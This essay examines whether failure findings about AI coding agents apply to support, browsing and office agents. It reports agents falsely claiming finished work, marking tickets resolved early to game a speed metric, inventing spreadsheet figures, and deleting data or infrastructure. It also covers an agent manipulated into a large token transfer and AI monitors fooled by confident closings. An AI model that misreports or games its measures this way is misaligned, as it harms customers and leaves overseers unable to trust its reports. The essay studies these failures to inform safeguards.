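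However, the testers were working in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, and some may have noticed the command and not cared. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims but agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

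In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't show that people are careless. But the contrast suggests that developers pay more attention to an agent's overall plan than to each command.

Missing a dangerous command matters less for the public record than for safety, because a developer who approves a deletion without reading it will still find the files gone. The mistake may even add to the record by allowing a failure that is very easy to notice.

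### One false report, three people

Mittal and colleagues collected an account from Reddit in which an agent said it had updated all 15 files but had missed one.

A developer can get a list of every changed line in a minute, and the fifteenth file would be missing from it. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants routinely checked this way, instead of trusting the agent's summary, after an agent had gone beyond its task. The Reddit user evidently skipped the check or misread it, because they found out only later. They would have known at once if the program had crashed.

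An office worker whose agent was supposed to put a new price into 15 contracts would probably have to open them to notice that it had missed one. If the worker opens three at random, the chance of finding that contract is 20%. It looks normal, so the mistake may surface months later, when the client pays the old price and everyone assumes a colleague forgot to change it. The agent's own account can make a mistake harder to notice. In one of the Magentic-UI runs, the log listed three items added to an online shopping cart, but the browser showed two, and the user believed the log.

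Even an office worker who traces the mistake to the agent has few obvious places to discuss it. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about using agents for research, writing and administration, but found only largely inactive ones with fewer than 100 members, so their data come from communities about coding and about agents in general. Reddit posts also aren't a reliable guide to what Reddit users experience. How often the posts described each kind of failure was almost unrelated to how many of the 73 survey participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03).

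For a customer, the equivalent is a support agent that handles 15 refunds, pays 14 and tells all 15 people that their money is on its way. The fifteenth customer will probably notice eventually that the money hasn't arrived, but may first blame the bank, then complain to the company, and never learn that an agent reported a payment it hadn't made. If the agent had instead falsely promised to add a nut allergy to a flight booking, the customer would see no sign of the failure until the meal arrived.

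The company could find the unpaid refund almost as easily as the developer finds the missing file, by comparing the agent's promises with the payment records, but it might not check. Another Reddit account in Mittal and colleagues' collection describes an agent that was judged on how fast it resolved support tickets, and learned to mark them as resolved before customers confirmed that they were. A manager who saw only the totals would have thought the agent was doing well. People are still the main check on agents in many companies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

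The refund is therefore not much harder to check than the file, but the person who loses money can't check it. A developer working alone is often the user, the person harmed and the holder of the evidence. But if a developer misses the fault in the billing program and releases it, other people get bills that ignore their refunds. Like the customer in the support chat, they are poorly placed to discover that an agent made the mistake, even though this time it was a coding agent.

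## What carries over from coding agents to other agents

Someone who knew AI agents only from the public record could easily come to believe six things about them:

- A typical failure is a dramatic deletion.
- People can usually undo the damage.
- The person who ran the agent is the one harmed.
- Failures come to light quickly.
- Agents with few reported failures have few failures.
- The right safeguards are backups, review of changes, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent's mistakes can't affect anything else.

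Coding cases give each of these some support, but most are doubtful even for coding agents, and they can be badly wrong for agents that answer customers, send email or spend money.

### Quiet failures

Customer-service agents often fail by claiming to have done something they haven't. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) searched the agents' closing messages in 1,730 failed conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, for claims of success. In one example, an agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. Agents claimed success at the end of 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones. That is about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations, including the successful ones.

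Browsing agents have a similar weakness. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) analyses 3,037 failed runs on tasks the researchers altered to make agents fail. For every agent that worked from a page's text, the most common failure was ending the run as finished when a required change was missing. In other runs, the agent made every required change but also altered data it should have left alone.

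Coding agents also fail in ways that users may not notice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports on their own work overstated success. One agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the web page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect there, and the user would have seen a normal page with no error.

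Tang and colleagues likewise found that in about nine in ten failures in coding logs, the developer lost only effort or trust. Deletions probably dominate the catalogues because people notice and report them. Failures of coding agents, like those of other agents, are therefore not usually dramatic.

### Undoing the damage

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the harm in their incidents was mostly limited because agents are concentrated in software work, where developers can often restore code and data from backups or a version history. They warn that this limited harm is not "a stable baseline", because the same behaviour would do more damage in agents with access to money or critical infrastructure.

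In one of their own cases, a user asked an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency project's reserves for a small payment, and manipulated it into sending about $270,000 worth of the project's tokens. The token's price fell by 60%. Restoring the agent's files from a backup would not have brought the tokens back.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have saved the earlier state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to a private file can meet all three, but emailing a contract to the wrong client fails the third, even if the client deletes it.

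They also rated 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 (57%) in the least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions and agreed with only half, but almost all of the changes were towards less recoverable classes. The 57% is a share of tools, not of actions, so it is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because agents use most of their calls for reading and small edits.

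A backup doesn't guarantee full recovery in software. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes that someone else had made since. Removing a database table that an agent had created could also erase a row that another person had added. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also classifies deleting a remote file as irreversible if the software running the agent doesn't control the file's storage.

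Researchers have paid little attention to undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Rolling back the agent itself can make things worse, since an agent that restarts from an earlier point may repeat a payment it has already made.

### Who is harmed, and how soon they know

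Developers who lose their own files to a coding agent are both users and victims, which is less common outside software. Of the nine cases in the earlier comparison, only the Instacart purchase and the deleted emails clearly harmed nobody but the person running the agent.

Coding agents' failures can also harm people other than their users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code destroyed a service's entire infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of students' submissions. The students presumably had no say in the decision to use a coding agent.

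How quickly people discover a failure seems to depend on whether someone affected can check the result. In the telecoms part of tau2-bench, the simulated customer can check whether the agent has solved the problem, and false claims of success made up only 3% of failures. The comparison with airlines and retail is imperfect. Advani says more tests of this kind are needed to establish the cause. The search for false claims also relied on phrases such as "successfully" and on mentions of refunds, which may suit airline and retail conversations better than one about a faulty phone.

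Without such a check, a false story can last a long time. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers for edits to an online encyclopedia. But the coding agent's $2,400 cloud bill also took six months to come to light, so discovery can be slow in software work too.

Slow discovery also makes a low number of reports hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish unreported failures from failures that never happened. If failures that affect customers are as unlikely to be published as in the earlier invented example, a retailer's agent could mislead thousands of people and have the same empty record as an agent that never made a false claim.

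### Reasons to expect similar failures

The strongest reason to generalise is that many kinds of agent run on the same models. Claude models power Claude Code and Cowork, and a Claude model powered the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. A weakness in the model should appear in all of these products unless the software around it compensates.

That surrounding software also often works similarly in coding agents and other agents. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails had compressed a long session and lost its instruction to ask first in the process. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that lost data through the same mechanism. It claimed to have saved files when their contents existed only in its working context. The user asked twice whether the files were there, and the agent said yes both times. The contents disappeared when the agent compressed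 the session.

False reports of success may also have a common cause in training. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) looked at reviews that agents partly delegated and left incomplete. Across six models, the agents failed to disclose the gaps in 83% to 100% of these runs. One possible explanation is that training often rewards work that looks complete even when it isn't. If so, the habit would carry over to any job, but the study didn't test this explanation.

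Agents also do a lot of other work by writing code. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded human workers and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents' rate of program use was 93.8%. They wrote programs even to design logos and make slides, for which people mostly used visual tools.

One task was to enter figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible numbers and produced the spreadsheet without saying so. The agent worked the way a programmer would, but its failure was clerical, and there was no program crash to alert anyone. The agents in this study date from 2025, and current ones are probably better at reading bills. Codex has spread to legal and recruiting departments, so findings about coding products now apply directly to some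 office work.

### Reasons to expect different ones

A coding agent can often run almost any command on a computer, while a company can limit its support agent to a few tools, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund below a fixed amount. A support agent with only those tools can't delete the company's database, but it can still make a promise that the company won't honour. The customer can't test that promise the way a programmer can test code.

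Even the same product can fail differently in a new setting. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) includes 1,500 runs in which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex attempted web tasks, including some in office software, communication and business operations. The agents failed in 633 of those runs (42%). Some filled in a record without saving it, or created a file on their own machine and never put it in the application where it belonged. A developer would find that file on the disk, but a colleague waiting for it in a shared folder would not.

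#### Failure categories

Researchers sort failures into categories, and these taxonomies show fairly well how far findings about coding agents apply to other agents. The broad categories apply across domains, but the detailed ones often don't, and the share of failures in each category can change completely.

Barke and colleagues developed nine broad failure categories from customer service, cloud incidents, and web and file tasks. They then used the categories, without changing the definitions, to label 45 failed runs from other settings, including software development. The categories remained usable, but invented information caused 18% of these failures, compared with 3% in customer service. Li and colleagues' more detailed list had a suitable category for 68 of 69 failures from papers published after they had made the list, although this tests the list on new papers more than on new kinds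 of work.

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models build a list of failure categories from agents' logs in each of six domains, such as competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. When they compared pairs of lists, an average of 14% of the categories on either list were on both. The overlap rose to 50% when they compared only broad families of failure, such as getting stuck in a loop. A programming agent may choose too slow an algorithm and a marketplace agent may negotiate badly, but both can loop. Some of the low overlap may come from the models' choice of words. The six domains also don't include customer service or ordinary office work.

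Joshi, whose experiment compared explanations of coding failures, says that the study's taxonomy doesn't transfer directly to other domains, and that conversational agents or research assistants would need their own categories, developed by the same method. But Joshi's counts suggest that the taxonomy may transfer better than that. Of the 32 failures, 28 were misunderstandings, planning failures or cases where the agent ran out of attempts, all of which could happen to any agent. Only four involved faulty code or missing tests.

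The share of failures of each type is less likely to carry over. Running out of attempts accounted for 18 of the 32 failures, and Joshi had capped the number of attempts at between 1 and 10. A higher cap would presumably have produced a different result with the same agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about another published breakdown of failures, which reflects the tasks, systems and permissions in that study and isn't a base rate even for coding agents.

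A company with a support agent would therefore do better to read a sample of its own logs than to adopt a list made for programmers. There is a little evidence that this helps. Cemri and colleagues derived 15 categories from 50 logs of an agent working on OfficeQA Pro, a test outside software repair. The agent solved 69 of 133 tasks with the list and 59 without it. This was a single run, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A list for professional work may also need categories that coding lists tend to lack. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, has a category for mistakes that an expert in the field would have avoided.

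### Safeguards

Sandboxes, backups and review of changes suit software because a developer can let an agent work on a copy and check the result before deploying it. A company can test a customer support agent in a sandbox, but the agent can't do its job there, since a refund has to reach the customer. A backup can restore the customer's order but can't unsend a message. Nobody can review every reply in a live chat without making the customer wait.

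Requiring approval for actions that are hard to undo carries over better, but it has drawbacks. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that contained no attack. The rule would have interrupted people 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. When Anthropic's testers had to approve action after action, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command. A company would probably do better to ask for approval only for large or unusual actions, cap what an agent can spend, and hold outgoing emails for a few minutes so someone can stop them.

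A second AI model that reads the conversation is poor at detecting false claims of success. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions, and the best combination scored 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task. A much simpler program that used word frequencies scored 0.83. A company can do even better by comparing what its agent promised with the company's payment and booking records.

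Limiting an agent's permissions is the lesson from coding agents that transfers most easily. An agent that only needs to read a database shouldn't be able to delete it, and an agent that only answers questions about refunds shouldn't be able to issue them.

### Whether coding agents deserve the attention

Coding failures go unreported too, which is one reply to worries about over-representation. Nanda and colleagues found misbehaviour in about 29% of coding sessions at Meta, where developers' agents could use more than a thousand tools, many of them company-specific. Hardly any of this misbehaviour would have become public.

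Under-reporting of coding failures doesn't remove the imbalance unless other failures are equally likely to become public, but it does make the public record a poor guide to coding agents as well. Developers at a bank could be misled by the deletions reported on X almost as badly as the manager of a call centre.

The other reply is that coding agents deserve the attention because people use them heavily and give them powerful permissions. I have no good objection to this as an argument about priorities.

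Coding accounts for about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. An agent with a command line can also delete a database, send an email or change who has access to a system, so it can make many of the same mistakes as other agents. Both facts are good reasons to put more safety work into coding agents, but neither makes coding agents' failures representative of what goes wrong in a support chat.

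The table sorts the main findings about coding agents by how well they are likely to apply to customer-service, browsing, office and operations agents.

| Finding about coding agents | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore or lose instructions | Likely | Other agents use the same models and also compress long sessions |
| They falsely report success | Likely | Tests of customer-service, browsing and office work show the same behaviour |
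| Broad permissions make mistakes more harmful | Likely | The damage depends on what an agent can reach, whatever its job |
| Broad failure categories, such as misread results | Likely | Researchers have used them in several domains |
| How often agents fail | Uncertain | Rates vary widely between tasks, and few tests compare kinds of work fairly |
| Detailed failure categories | Uncertain | Some depend on the tools and subject, and few studies cover ordinary office work |
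| Human approval prevents serious mistakes | Uncertain | It works only if people read the requests and have time to answer |
| The share of failures in each category | Unlikely | It depends on the tasks, permissions and limits in each study |
| Most damage is recoverable | Unlikely, except for some operations work | Nobody can restore a payment or a sent message from a backup |
| The user is the victim and holds the evidence | Unlikely for customer service, uncertain elsewhere | Companies run support agents and keep the logs, while customers bear the loss |
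| Serious failures are obvious | Unlikely, except for deletions and outages | A false promise or a wrong figure gives no warning |
| Sandboxes and backups are the main safeguards | Unlikely, except for testing and data recovery | Many agents have to act on people and systems outside the sandbox |
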